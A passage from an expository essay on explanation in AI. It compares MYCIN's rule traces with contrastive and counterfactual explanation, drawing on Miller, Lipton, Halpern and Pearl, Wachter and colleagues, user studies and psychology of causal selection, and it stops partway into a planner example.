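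BLAH could also summarize a whole chain of reasoning in a single statement. MYCIN's WHY command could combine several rules if the physician added a number for the level of detail, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom used this option. Miller notes that BLAH tailored its explanations using a simple model of what the user knew. Weiner justified this with Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

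BLAH might have scored 2 under the 2017 survey's rules, depending on whether the psycholinguistic studies counted as experiments. It seems to have used research on human explanation more directly than almost anything on the workshop's list. But one program isn't enough to show that this was normal practice, and the commercial shells followed MYCIN instead.

Other early researchers paid attention to users in ways that the survey wasn't designed to detect. Swartout, for example, learned what people wanted to know from questions he collected before he designed XPLAIN, without using any published theory. A 1991 article he wrote with Paris and Moore on the design of explainable expert systems was on the workshop's list and scored 0 on both measures. In the same year, Southwick covered users' requirements in his review of explanation in knowledge-based systems.

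Shane Mueller and colleagues, including Clancey, similarly complained in their 2019 review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, that XAI researchers had ignored decades of research on explanation in expert systems. In 2021 they added that XAI projects often begin with an algorithm based on an untested idea of explanation and never find out whether it helps users. They proposed starting from principles drawn from about forty years of work on explanations for users.

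The workshop's list is consistent with their complaint. Judging by the titles, only one of its 23 papers was about expert systems, and the list did not include Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors. An XAI researcher who read all the psychology Miller recommends could still miss the evidence that auditors found justifications more persuasive than rule traces. That experiment is more directly relevant to XAI than most studies of how people explain things to each other, because the auditors were responding to what they believed were a program's explanations.

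## Explaining why one thing happened rather than another

Miller's first finding was that people ask why one thing, P, happened rather than another, Q. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls P the fact and Q the foil. The foil is often what the person asking expected to happen, so it helps the explainer work out what that person has not understood.

People often leave the foil unstated, and the same question can have several possible foils. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used to make this point. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

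An answer can also be true without explaining why the fact happened rather than the foil. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

MYCIN's WHY command had the same ambiguity. It explained why the program asked a question rather than skipping it, but not why it asked that question rather than a different one.

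Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and a good answer then follows an unbroken chain of causes over time. A rule trace comes fairly close to such an answer. But Van Bouwel and Weber agree that people typically ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, as a program's diagnosis does when a physician disagrees with it.

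### Lipton's difference condition

Under Lipton's difference condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of ...". The history of not-Q is whatever actually led to Q not happening. In the air conditioner example, being hot fails this condition because it belongs to the histories of both P and not-Q.

Another philosopher, Temple, had argued that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that the second question takes much more to answer. Explaining why a barn burned down and why it didn't stay standing would mean giving all the causes of the fire, including the oxygen in the air, and also saying why barns don't normally burn, which is more than people who ask about the fire want to know.

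Miller's imaginary program for classifying pictures of arthropods shows how much the difference condition can leave out. The program distinguishes four animals by five features, including whether they have compound eyes (eyes made of many small units).

| Animal | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
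| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A rule in MYCIN's style would classify an animal as a bee if it has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A trace would display all five conditions. Suppose a user expected a fly and asks why the program chose a bee instead. Flies also have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so these features can't explain the choice. The program should answer that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings.

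The explainer may not need all of the facts. Miller observes that someone who knew only the number of wings could still answer satisfactorily that a bee has four wings and a fly has two, even though they couldn't give the full cause of the classification. Miller takes this as further evidence that a contrastive question is different from a pair of ordinary ones.

### The formal version

To make the difference condition precise enough for a computer, Miller builds on a theory of causes by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In this theory, a causal model consists of variables and functions. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and the functions calculate the rest. An event is a variable having a particular value, such as "wings = 4".

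An event or group of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the cause and the outcome occurred. Second, the outcome would not have occurred if the variables in the cause had taken some other values while chosen other variables were held at their actual values. Third, the cause contains no unnecessary parts. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

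The definition of a contrastive cause uses the following symbols. The last column applies them to the stinger in the question about the bee and the fly.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | The causal model | The five features, the output, and the functions connecting them |
| *u* | The context, meaning the values that come from outside the model | The animal in the picture is really a bee |
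| φ | The fact | Output = bee |
| ψ | The foil | Output = fly |
| *X* | The variable or variables that the explanation cites | Stinger |
| *x* | The actual value of *X* | Yes |
| *y* | The value of *X* that would help to produce the foil | No |
| *W*, *w* | Variables to change in an imagined case, and their new values | Stinger = no, wings = 2 |

The pair ⟨*X* = *x*, *X* = *y*⟩ is a contrastive cause of ⟨φ, ψ⟩ in the situation (*M*, *u*) if it meets five conditions:

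1. *X* = *x* is a partial cause of φ in (*M*, *u*).
2. ψ is false in (*M*, *u*).
3. For some *W* and *w*, *X* = *y* is a partial cause of ψ in the situation (*M*<sub>*W*←*w*</sub>, *u*), which is the same as the real one except that the variables *W* have the values *w*.
4. *X* = *x* and *X* = *y* have no events in common.
5. *X* is as large as possible, so no larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

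The stinger meets all four conditions. Without it, the program would not have output "bee", because no row of the table describes a stingerless bee and the program outputs "unknown" when no row matches. The actual output is not "fly". In an imagined picture with no stinger and two wings, the output would be "fly", and the missing stinger would be one of the causes. Finally, the stinger's values in the two pictures, "yes" and "no", are different. The wings meet the conditions for similar reasons, which gives a second pair, ⟨wings = 4, wings = 2⟩. The legs fail the fourth condition because both animals have six.

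Miller also proves that switching all of the differences together would make the foil true. In the example, removing the stinger and two of the wings changes the classification from bee to fly. Removing only the stinger would produce "unknown", so a user who heard about the stinger alone could wrongly conclude that it was the only difference.

The third condition limits which foils can be answered this way. A program that can only classify arthropods wouldn't output "octopus" in any imagined case, so it can't cite a difference between a spider and an octopus. It has to tell the user that the foil is impossible, as Miller's imaginary program did.

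Some contrastive questions compare two real events, such as why the program called one picture a bee but another a fly. The second event is called a surrogate rather than a foil, because it really happened. Miller extends the definition to cover these questions, including ones about two versions of a program, where the answer can be that a function changed. For example, MYCIN's developers changed its formula for conflicting evidence. Someone who asked why the same patient then got different results would have needed to hear about the formula, since the findings were the same.

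A contrastive cause becomes an explanation when it tells the person receiving it something new. Miller represents that person's knowledge as *K*, the set of contexts they consider possible, and requires the explanation to cite something they were unsure about. In one example, a planning program chooses one action over another because it has the first action's goal but not the second's. A user who already knows that the program has the first goal only needs to hear that it lacks the second.

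This last step has a technical fault because Miller based it on an early definition of explanation that Halpern has since revised, as McAreavey and Liu (2023) show in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the explainee has ruled nothing out. Both should count as possible explanations, but the early definition yields none. In other cases it adds irrelevant details. McAreavey and Liu offer two replacements based on later definitions, which keep the comparison between fact and foil.

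### What changes with the foil

The contents of the arthropod table stay the same whatever the user asks, but the right answer depends on the foil.

| Question | Features that drop out | Features that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Why a bee and not a fly? | Legs, eyes, compound eyes | Stinger (yes, not no), wings (4, not 2) |
| Why a bee and not a beetle? | Legs, compound eyes | Stinger (yes, not no), eyes (5, not 2), wings (4, not 2) |
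| Why a bee and not a spider? | None | All five |
| Why a fly and not a beetle? | Legs, stinger, compound eyes, wings | Eyes (5, not 2) |

The number of eyes matters to a user who expected a beetle but not to one who expected a fly. A single display of the bee rule can therefore suit both users only if it contains everything, and they must then find the part they need.

The table also shows that a contrastive answer is not always shorter than the full rule. Bees and spiders differ in all five features, so for this question the contrastive answer is as long as the rule, and longer if it gives the values for both animals. Lipton thought such questions would be unusual, because a sensible foil has a history largely similar to the fact's. People are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than why it is a crow rather than an emu.

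Even a suitable foil may leave several differences to choose from. In Miller's sample dialogue, a user asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program's answer mentions only the eight legs. According to his table, the two animals also differ in their wings and in the number and type of their eyes. The difference condition permits the short answer because it requires only one causal difference, but it gives no reason to choose legs over wings.

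### Why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus

MYCIN could answer some questions that named a foil. In an exchange printed by Scott and colleagues, a physician asks why the program ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. MYCIN replies that one rule, RULE033, could have identified the organism as streptococcus but did not succeed. When the physician enters the rule's number to find out why, MYCIN answers that it never tried RULE033 because the rule's second condition, that the organism is a coccus, was already known to be false. The physician then asks why coccus was rejected, and MYCIN replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which rules out every other shape.

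This is a better answer than a list of the rules for *E. coli*, the program's leading candidate. It is short and accurate, and it is about the bacterium the physician had in mind. It also identifies the organism's shape as the observation the disagreement depends on.

But MYCIN explained only why the foil failed, without comparing it with the fact. A contrastive answer would be that ORGANISM-1 is a rod, as *E. coli* is, while streptococcus is round. A physician can easily supply the missing comparison here, because the shapes of common bacteria are basic knowledge and the foil was impossible.

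The comparison is much harder when both candidates remain possible. MYCIN identified ORGANISM-1 as *E. coli* with a certainty of .74 or *Bacteroides* with a certainty of .7. Someone might reasonably ask why *E. coli* ranked higher, but none of MYCIN's question types accepted two candidates at once, so the physician had to ask about each separately. The answer about *E. coli* listed three rules, the last of which, RULE003, raised the certainty from .55 to .74. The answer about *Bacteroides* listed only RULE095.

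These two answers contain a difference of the kind that Lipton describes. RULE003 supported *E. coli*, and no corresponding rule appears in the history of *Bacteroides*. Without RULE003, *E. coli* would have stopped at .55 and *Bacteroides* would have come first. The rule supports members of the organism's category, which MYCIN had concluded was Enterobacteriaceae, and *Bacteroides* doesn't belong to that family. The program had the information to explain this, but the physician had to notice the extra rule, do the subtraction and know the classification. Miller makes the same criticism of recent systems that answer a contrastive question with separate, complete explanations of the fact and the foil.

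MYCIN's answer about streptococcus also depended on the physician naming streptococcus. If the physician had asked how the program identified the organism as *E. coli*, the reply would have been the same whichever organism they had expected. Physicians can usually name a plausible alternative, but a student may not know which bacteria to consider. Miller suggests that programs could sometimes ask for the foil and otherwise infer it, for instance from what would be normal in the situation or from where the person is looking.

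The reply was brief partly because only one rule could have concluded streptococcus. MYCIN listed five rules for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. If all five had failed for some organism, the program would have printed their numbers and explained each failure only if the physician asked about it. The five reasons might have been the same or completely different, and the program could not combine them.

A failed condition also doesn't show what would have made the foil true. MYCIN reported one false condition of RULE033 and gave no information about the others. If the organism had been a coccus, the rule might still have failed, or supported streptococcus only weakly. Unlike Miller's full set of differences, MYCIN's answer doesn't guarantee that the foil would have occurred.

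### Counterfactual explanations

Later XAI researchers have taken up the question of what would have changed the outcome. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led the program to a different output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a message telling a rejected applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been above $3,000.

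Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the approach popular in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They treat the search for an explanation as an optimisation problem:

min over *x′*, max over *λ*, of *λ*(*f*(*x′*) - *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

*x* is the applicant's original data and *x′* is an altered version of it. The function *f* is the model, so *f*(*x′*) is its output for the altered data, and *y′* is the output the applicant wanted. The first term is large when *f*(*x′*) is far from *y′*. The second term, *d*(*x*, *x′*), is the distance between the original and altered data. The number *λ* determines how much a wrong output counts relative to the size of the change, and the search raises it until the output is close enough to *y′*.

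Suppose the model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, approves incomes above $3,000, and has refused someone who earns $2,800. An altered income of $2,900 is close to the real one but still gives 0, so the first term penalises it. An income of $5,000 gives 1 but is further from the real income than necessary. The search therefore ends just above $3,000, and the explanation is that the applicant would have been approved with about $200 more income.

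Most applicants have more than one feature, so the distance is the sum of the changes to all of them. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, so that dollars of income and years of employment become comparable. This measure also tends to favour changing only a few features.

The method needs only the model's outputs or, in practice, a way to calculate how they change when the input changes slightly. It doesn't need readable rules like MYCIN's, so it can also work on a neural network.

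Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are easy to confuse, partly because some authors call the foil a counterfactual. Miller uses "foil" for an outcome that didn't happen and "counterfactual" for a case in which a cause didn't happen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). A counterfactual explanation shows what changes to the input would alter the outcome, while a contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the unchanged input.

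In their experiment, for example, a program recommends pilates to Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. A counterfactual explanation is that the program might have recommended resistance training if Natalie had not wanted to become more flexible. The user learns something about the exercises from the contrastive explanation, and learns what the recommendation depended on from the counterfactual one.

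Contrastive and counterfactual explanations coincide when the user specifies the other outcome. For the picture of the bee, the smallest change that alters the output is a change to any one feature, which gives "unknown". This is a correct counterfactual, but it is of little use to someone who expected a fly. To reach "fly", the search must change both the stinger and the wings, which are also the two contrastive causes. Buçinca and colleagues note that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. For example, an applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan can only be asking why the bank refused it rather than approved it.

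Usually many changes would produce the desired outcome, and whoever provides the explanation can choose among them. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been above $3,000, their job tenure ten years longer and the loan $100,000 smaller. The bank would also have approved the same application from a man, but it deliberately doesn't mention this. Both statements are true of the model. The formula would probably have selected the change of gender alone, so the bank would have had to exclude gender from the search or overrule the result.

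### Tests with users

Several studies suggest that people want contrastive explanations. Lim and Dey found that users of context-aware applications, which respond to things like location and activity, often asked "why not?" questions. Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual pilot particularly looked for information about alternatives. According to Buçinca and colleagues, clinicians in a study by Jacobs and colleagues preferred explanations that compared a system's suggestion with the existing standard of care. As with the 1980 survey of physicians, these preferences don't show whether the explanations improve decisions.

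In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Mark Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations and found that only 21 per cent had been tested with users. Many of the papers appealed to psychology to justify their methods. Miller had recommended citing research on how people explain things, but doing so evidently did not lead most developers to check whether their own explanations worked.

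Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations more directly, in an online experiment with 628 people published in 2025. They wanted to know whether the explanations helped people learn. Earlier work by Gajos and Mamykina had found that people who received a system's recommendations with explanations didn't become better at the task, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that the type of explanation was part of the problem. Most systems give what they call unilateral explanations, which list everything in favour of the recommendation, as MYCIN's answer about *E. coli* did.

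The participants chose exercises for fictional people such as Natalie from a list of seven. The researchers had worked with an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, to define which exercise suited each person. They picked this task because laypeople can understand it but, like a clinician choosing a treatment, still have to weigh several considerations. Each participant was in one of five groups:

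| Group | What participants received |
|---|---|
| No AI | No recommendation or explanation |
| Unilateral | A recommendation and all the reasons for it |
| Predicted foil | A recommendation compared with the choice that a model expected people to make |
| Random foil | A recommendation compared with a randomly selected alternative |
| Participant's own foil | A recommendation that appeared after they had made a choice, compared with that choice |

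To predict the foil, the researchers trained a model on decisions that people had made. For Natalie, it predicted resistance training, which the screen presented as what many people would choose. Another part of the program found where the two exercises differed. A large language model then turned the differences into prose and added common knowledge, such as how pilates improves flexibility. The unilateral explanation covered intensity, goals and Natalie's preference for indoor group activities, while the contrastive one covered only flexibility.

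People who saw a predicted foil improved their own decision-making significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations, and their decisions with the system's help were no less accurate. This result is stronger evidence for contrastive explanation than increased agreement with the system would be.

The effect of the choice of foil is less clear. The group with predicted foils learned more than the group with random foils, but the difference was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from comparing any two options, or from reading a shorter explanation. The experiment measured only short-term learning, and the participants were choosing exercises for fictional people. Physicians, who start with far more knowledge, might respond differently.

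The experiment also offers a partial solution to the problem of unstated foils, which is to predict them. The most reliable way to discover someone's foil is to have them answer first, as the fifth group did. But this group didn't learn significantly more or decide more accurately than the group with predicted foils, and its members felt less competent, less independent and less connected to the AI. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to dislike having a program criticise each choice they made.

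Predicting the foil avoids this, as well as a weakness in many automatic methods, which use whichever alternative is closest according to the model, though a person may not consider it. However, everyone who saw a given case got the same predicted foil, so it could be wrong for anyone who didn't think like the average participant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that models fitted to each individual might help people learn more.

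## Choosing what to say to a particular listener

Even with a well-chosen foil, an explainer may have more causes to cite than the listener wants to hear. The explainer still has to decide which to mention and whether to include probabilities, and judge how much the listener already knows. Miller's other three findings are about these decisions. A rule trace prints the whole rule in the same form for everyone, so it leaves all of them to the reader.

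### Which causes people mention

Miller quotes the philosopher Norwood Hanson on a death in a road accident. A physician might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. All of them can be right. John Stuart Mill thought that choosing one cause over the others was essentially arbitrary. Hesslow disagreed because people seem to choose in similar ways.

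The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran an experiment on these choices. Participants read a story in which a truck hits Mr Jones's car and kills him. The accident depends on several events, including Mr Jones driving through a yellow light and the truck's teenage driver having taken drugs. In one version, Mr Jones takes an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he takes his normal route but leaves a little early. The participants imagined they were members of his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only".

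People who had read about the unusual route were more likely to wish that he had gone the normal way, and those who had read about the early departure were more likely to wish that he had left at the usual time. They focused on whatever was abnormal, which wasn't simply the least probable event. Participants whom Kahneman and Tversky asked to imagine being the truck driver's family instead more often imagined undoing something the driver had done. Hilton later mapped the causes in this story of a few paragraphs and found more than 20 events and 30 causes.

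The experiment shows which events people undo in their imagination, but explaining is a different task. If someone asked why Mr Jones died, a relative who says "if only he had taken the usual road" might still answer that a driver on drugs hit him.

According to Hilton and Slugoski's theory of abnormal conditions, people explain an event by the conditions that were unusual. For example, people explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 by its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every launch, while most shuttles don't have faulty seals. Miller says several later experiments support the theory.

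People also favour causes that someone controlled or intended. Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about Mr Bianchi, who arrives home late to find his wife dying. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as abnormal traffic, had also delayed him. When participants imagined the story going differently, they overwhelmingly removed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. McCloy and Byrne used a similar story in which the man controlled all the delays. People were more likely to name inappropriate delays, such as stopping for a burger, as causes. In an experiment by Hilton and colleagues, participants rated explanations of an accident on an icy road. They preferred a person deliberately spraying the road to a person wetting it by accident, and preferred either to a storm.

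Most of these stories involve a death or an accident, where people may be looking for someone to blame. A physician who asks why MYCIN suspects a particular bacterium usually isn't looking for blame, so a preference for deliberate acts may matter much less. The preference for abnormal causes applies more easily. Of the five conditions in MYCIN's alcoholism rule, someone explaining the conclusion to a colleague would probably mention only the alcoholism, since the others, such as a bacterial infection, hold for many patients with meningitis. MYCIN had no basis for that choice because its rules didn't record which conditions were unusual.

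Leaving out the ordinary conditions can also hide a mistake. If the program had wrongly concluded that the meningitis was bacterial, an explanation that mentioned only the alcoholism would not prompt the physician to check that conclusion.

Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility lets a program rank causes without knowing what is normal. The responsibility of a cause is

1 / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes it would take before removing the cause prevented the outcome. Suppose three rules support a conclusion and any one of them would have been enough. Two must fail before the third makes a difference, so *N* is 2 and each rule has a responsibility of 1/3. If the conclusion had needed all three, *N* would be 0 and each would be fully responsible.

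Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the measure on teams whose members each counted the triangles in a picture and then won or lost together. It predicted how participants divided responsibility among the members better than two simpler measures did. But it can't distinguish between the five conditions of the alcoholism rule, because the rule applies only when all five are met and each therefore scores 1.

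How many causes people want also depends on their goal. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they included all the causes). People understood the program best when explanations were both sound and complete, but these took more effort to use. Sound explanations that left out causes were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

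This evidence, which comes from people using a program, seriously qualifies the finding that people want one or two causes. A short answer may satisfy someone who asks about a single decision but still be a poor way to learn how the program works. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming the user, and Miller points out that these aims conflict.

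### What a certainty factor explains

Miller claims that citing a probability or a statistical pattern in an explanation is less effective than citing a cause. His heading for this finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", is stronger than the claim, since he accepts that truth and likelihood are important in an explanation. In one of his examples, a student asks why they got only 50 per cent in an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50 per cent won't satisfy them. Hearing why most students scored that would help, and hearing why they themselves did would help more.

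The same objection applies to MYCIN's certainty factors. A physician can learn from the .8 in RULE037 how strongly an organism's stain, shape and oxygen requirement suggest that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, but not why.

How strong the objection is depends on what is being asked. In an example from Josephson and Josephson, someone draws a ball from a bag that contains only red balls. The bag's contents explain why a red ball came out, but not why that ball is red. It is red because somebody painted it. Similarly, a rule and its certainty factor explain why MYCIN concluded that an organism is *E. coli*, because they produced that conclusion, but they don't explain why the organism is *E. coli*.

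A physician can also judge from the numbers how sure to be, which isn't possible from a causal story. For ORGANISM-1, MYCIN's certainty was almost as high for *Bacteroides* as for *E. coli*. A physician who heard only a satisfying account of why it was *E. coli* might choose a drug that didn't cover the other candidate. Unlike Miller's student, who already knows the exam result, a physician using MYCIN has to act while the organism's identity is still in doubt.

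Miller also argues that people don't always prefer the most probable explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. She might have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, or she might be pregnant. Participants preferred the pregnancy explanation, which accounts for all three symptoms with one cause.

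That preference could have been a sensible guess about probability, since three separate misfortunes at once are unlikely. Lombrozo therefore ran similar experiments in which several diseases together were more likely than a single disease that explained all the symptoms. People who weren't told how common the diseases were chose the single disease. People who were told still tended to choose it, though less strongly, and switched only when the combination was much more likely. The preference weakened again when Lombrozo also told people the probability of the diseases occurring together, so they didn't have to work it out.

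These experiments are closer to MYCIN's task than the stories about accidents, and they provide little support for giving people the explanations they like. Patients can have two diseases at once, so a program that favoured the simpler diagnosis because users found it more satisfying would encourage an error. In Lombrozo's experiments, a clearly stated probability helped to correct that error.

A program can also explain a number by giving the causes behind it. In 1982, Wallis and Shortliffe described a prototype that does this. It has a rule for inferring that a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down (hemolysis) from a high level of the pigment bilirubin in the amniotic fluid. When the user asks why, the program answers that hemolysis releases bilirubin into the fetus's blood, from which it passes into the fluid. It adds that inferring hemolysis from bilirubin is less certain, because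 the mother's blood can also get into the fluid through an injury or an earlier amniocentesis (drawing off some of the fluid with a needle).

Bayes' theorem shows how these other causes affect the number:

P(cause *i* given effect) = P(effect given cause *i*) × P(cause *i*) / the sum, over every cause *j*, of P(effect given cause *j*) × P(cause *j*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of patients have fetal hemolysis, which raises bilirubin 95 per cent of the time. Another 5 per cent have maternal blood in the fluid, which raises bilirubin 60 per cent of the time. If nothing else raises bilirubin, the probability of hemolysis in a patient with a high level is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.030) = 0.76. If maternal blood were twice as common, the probability would fall to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.060) = 0.61, although hemolysis would still raise bilirubin just as often.

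Wallis and Shortliffe didn't calculate their certainties this way, because medical researchers seldom know the frequencies, and the frequencies vary from place to place. They recommended asking an expert for the number instead. But unlike a certainty factor alone, a list of the other causes helps a physician decide how to reduce the uncertainty, for example by finding out whether the patient has had an amniocentesis.

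### Grice's maxims and the rule display

Miller's last finding is that explanation is a social act. Hilton divides it into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened, then tries to resolve what puzzles the listener by filling a gap in their knowledge.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust to that gap. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained to another person, who was really a researcher, why George had done it. Some participants had been told that this listener already knew about George, some that the listener knew about the circumstances, and the rest that the listener knew about neither. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener hadn't heard about, so explanations of the same event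 differed between listeners.

Hilton argues that explanations should follow the rules of cooperative conversation that Paul Grice set out in 1975. Grice grouped these rules, or maxims, under four headings. The table applies them to MYCIN's rule displays.

| Heading | What the speaker should do | How MYCIN's displays compare |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have enough evidence for | Mostly follow it. MYCIN really did use the rule, although the rule could be wrong. |
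| Quantity | Give as much information as the listener needs, and no more | Break it in both directions. They repeat findings the physician has just typed in and omit the medical reason for the rule. |
| Relation | Be relevant | Partly follow it. The rule bears on the question, but some of its conditions and conclusions may not. |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Often break it, as with the phrase "air conformation". |

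Wallis and Shortliffe give an example of a display with too little information. A physician asks MYCIN whether to treat a *Pseudomonas* infection of the blood with carbenicillin. MYCIN's first choices combine carbenicillin with tobramycin, gentamicin or amikacin, and its second choices are those three drugs without carbenicillin. The display leaves out the reason for pairing the drugs, which is that they reinforce each other.

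Breaking a maxim can mislead people, because listeners assume the speaker is following it and draw conclusions from that. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. If someone asks what you thought of the food and you reply that it was certainly healthy, they will probably gather that you didn't enjoy it. A student who saw a plan in the arbitrary order of MYCIN's questions made the same kind of inference.

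Extra information can mislead in a similar way. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also received irrelevant facts about him. Compared with participants who knew only the hours, they predicted higher grades when he studied 3 hours and lower grades when he studied 31. They seem to have assumed that the other facts mattered too, and so gave the hours less weight. Miller warns that including the less relevant parts of a causal chain could dilute the important parts in the same way.

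But another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that the effect might not occur with every program. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the facts about David had been picked at random. Irrelevant facts misled people only when they could assume that somebody had selected those facts deliberately. A physician who knows that MYCIN prints every condition of a rule automatically may therefore be able to ignore the irrelevant ones, though someone who takes the display for a considered answer probably can't.

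### Kidney stones at different levels of expertise

To give the right amount of information, a program needs an estimate of what the user knows. GUIDON, the program that taught students with MYCIN's rules, put each student into one of four categories, from beginner to expert. In Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype, users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

The builder of the knowledge base also gave each concept one score for complexity and another for how important it was to understanding the subject. Wallis and Shortliffe illustrate the method with a simplified causal chain from overactive parathyroid glands, in the neck, to kidney stones.

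| Concept, from first cause to final effect | Complexity | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) | 3 | 8 |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger inside cells) | 9 | 1 |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 |
| Hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 | 8 |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 |
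| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 |

The program adds 2 to the user's expertise to get a level of detail. It mentions concepts whose complexity is between the user's expertise and this level, inclusive. It always includes the concepts at both ends of the chain that the user asked about, and it fills any gaps with broader statements.

If a user with an expertise of 3 asks how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones, the range is 3 to 5. Of the six concepts between the disease and the stones, only hypercalcemia falls in that range, so the answer has two steps: hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia, and hypercalcemia causes kidney stones.

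When the user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit by 2. The range is now 3 to 7, which adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium to the answer. The new answer has four steps. Hyperparathyroidism increases bone breakdown, which causes hypercalcemia. The hypercalcemia puts more calcium in the urine, and this causes the stones.

Finally, the user changes the expertise setting to 7 and asks how hyperparathyroidism increases bone breakdown. With a range of 7 to 9, the program answers that the condition raises cyclic AMP, which makes the osteoclasts more active, and they break down bone.

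Selecting concepts by complexity alone would sometimes exclude the central idea. For a user with an expertise of 6, the range is 6 to 8, so hypercalcemia, with a complexity of 3, falls outside it. The program therefore also includes any concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise. Hypercalcemia has an importance of 8, so it just qualifies, and the user gets an answer in five steps.

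The scores can still produce a strange answer. If a user with an expertise of 9 asked the original question, the range would be 9 to 11 and no concept would qualify on importance alone. The program would reply that hyperparathyroidism raises cyclic AMP, which causes kidney stones. Both statements follow from the chain, but the answer leaves out calcium. The method assumes that experts want the most difficult steps, but they may want the same central link as other users.

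Rules had complexity scores too. If the rule linking two suitable concepts was too difficult for the user, the program added a short written reason for the rule. It could also summarize a conclusion with several causes. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it first named only the two likely causes, prolonged bed rest and cancer. If the user asked for more, it described how each one released calcium from bone.

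The shorter answers came from a network of causes that the program could also reason with, so leaving out a step made an answer less complete but not false.

Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype chose concepts only by difficulty and importance. It took no account of a foil or of what was unusual about the patient, so two users with the same rating got the same answer even if different things had surprised them. A single rating also describes a person's knowledge poorly, since a kidney specialist may know little about bone. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested rating users separately in different areas and correcting a rating when a user asked about something the program had treated as known. They left both ideas for future work and reported no trial with users.

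### A planner that could answer the next question

Another approach is to give a reasonable explanation and see where the user gets stuck. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, described a system that used feedback in this way. It was part of a project on explainable expert systems at the University of Southern California. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, criticizes conventional systems for their "one-shot" explanations. These systems could present each explanation in only one way, so a user who didn't understand it couldn't get a different one.

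The project's planner treated an explanation as a series of actions for achieving goals, such as teaching the user a concept or persuading them to do something. Moore and Paris (1989) report in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* that it had more than 60 strategies for achieving such goals, called plan operators. Each operator specified its intended effect on the user, when it applied, the main thing to communicate, and any supporting material.

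Moore and Paris work through an example from the Program Enhancement Advisor, an expert system that suggested improvements to the style of LISP programs. A user wants to make a program easier to maintain, and the system recommends using the command `setf` in place of `setq`. The planner builds this plan for the explanation:

- **Goal: the user intends to make the replacement.** Recommend it.
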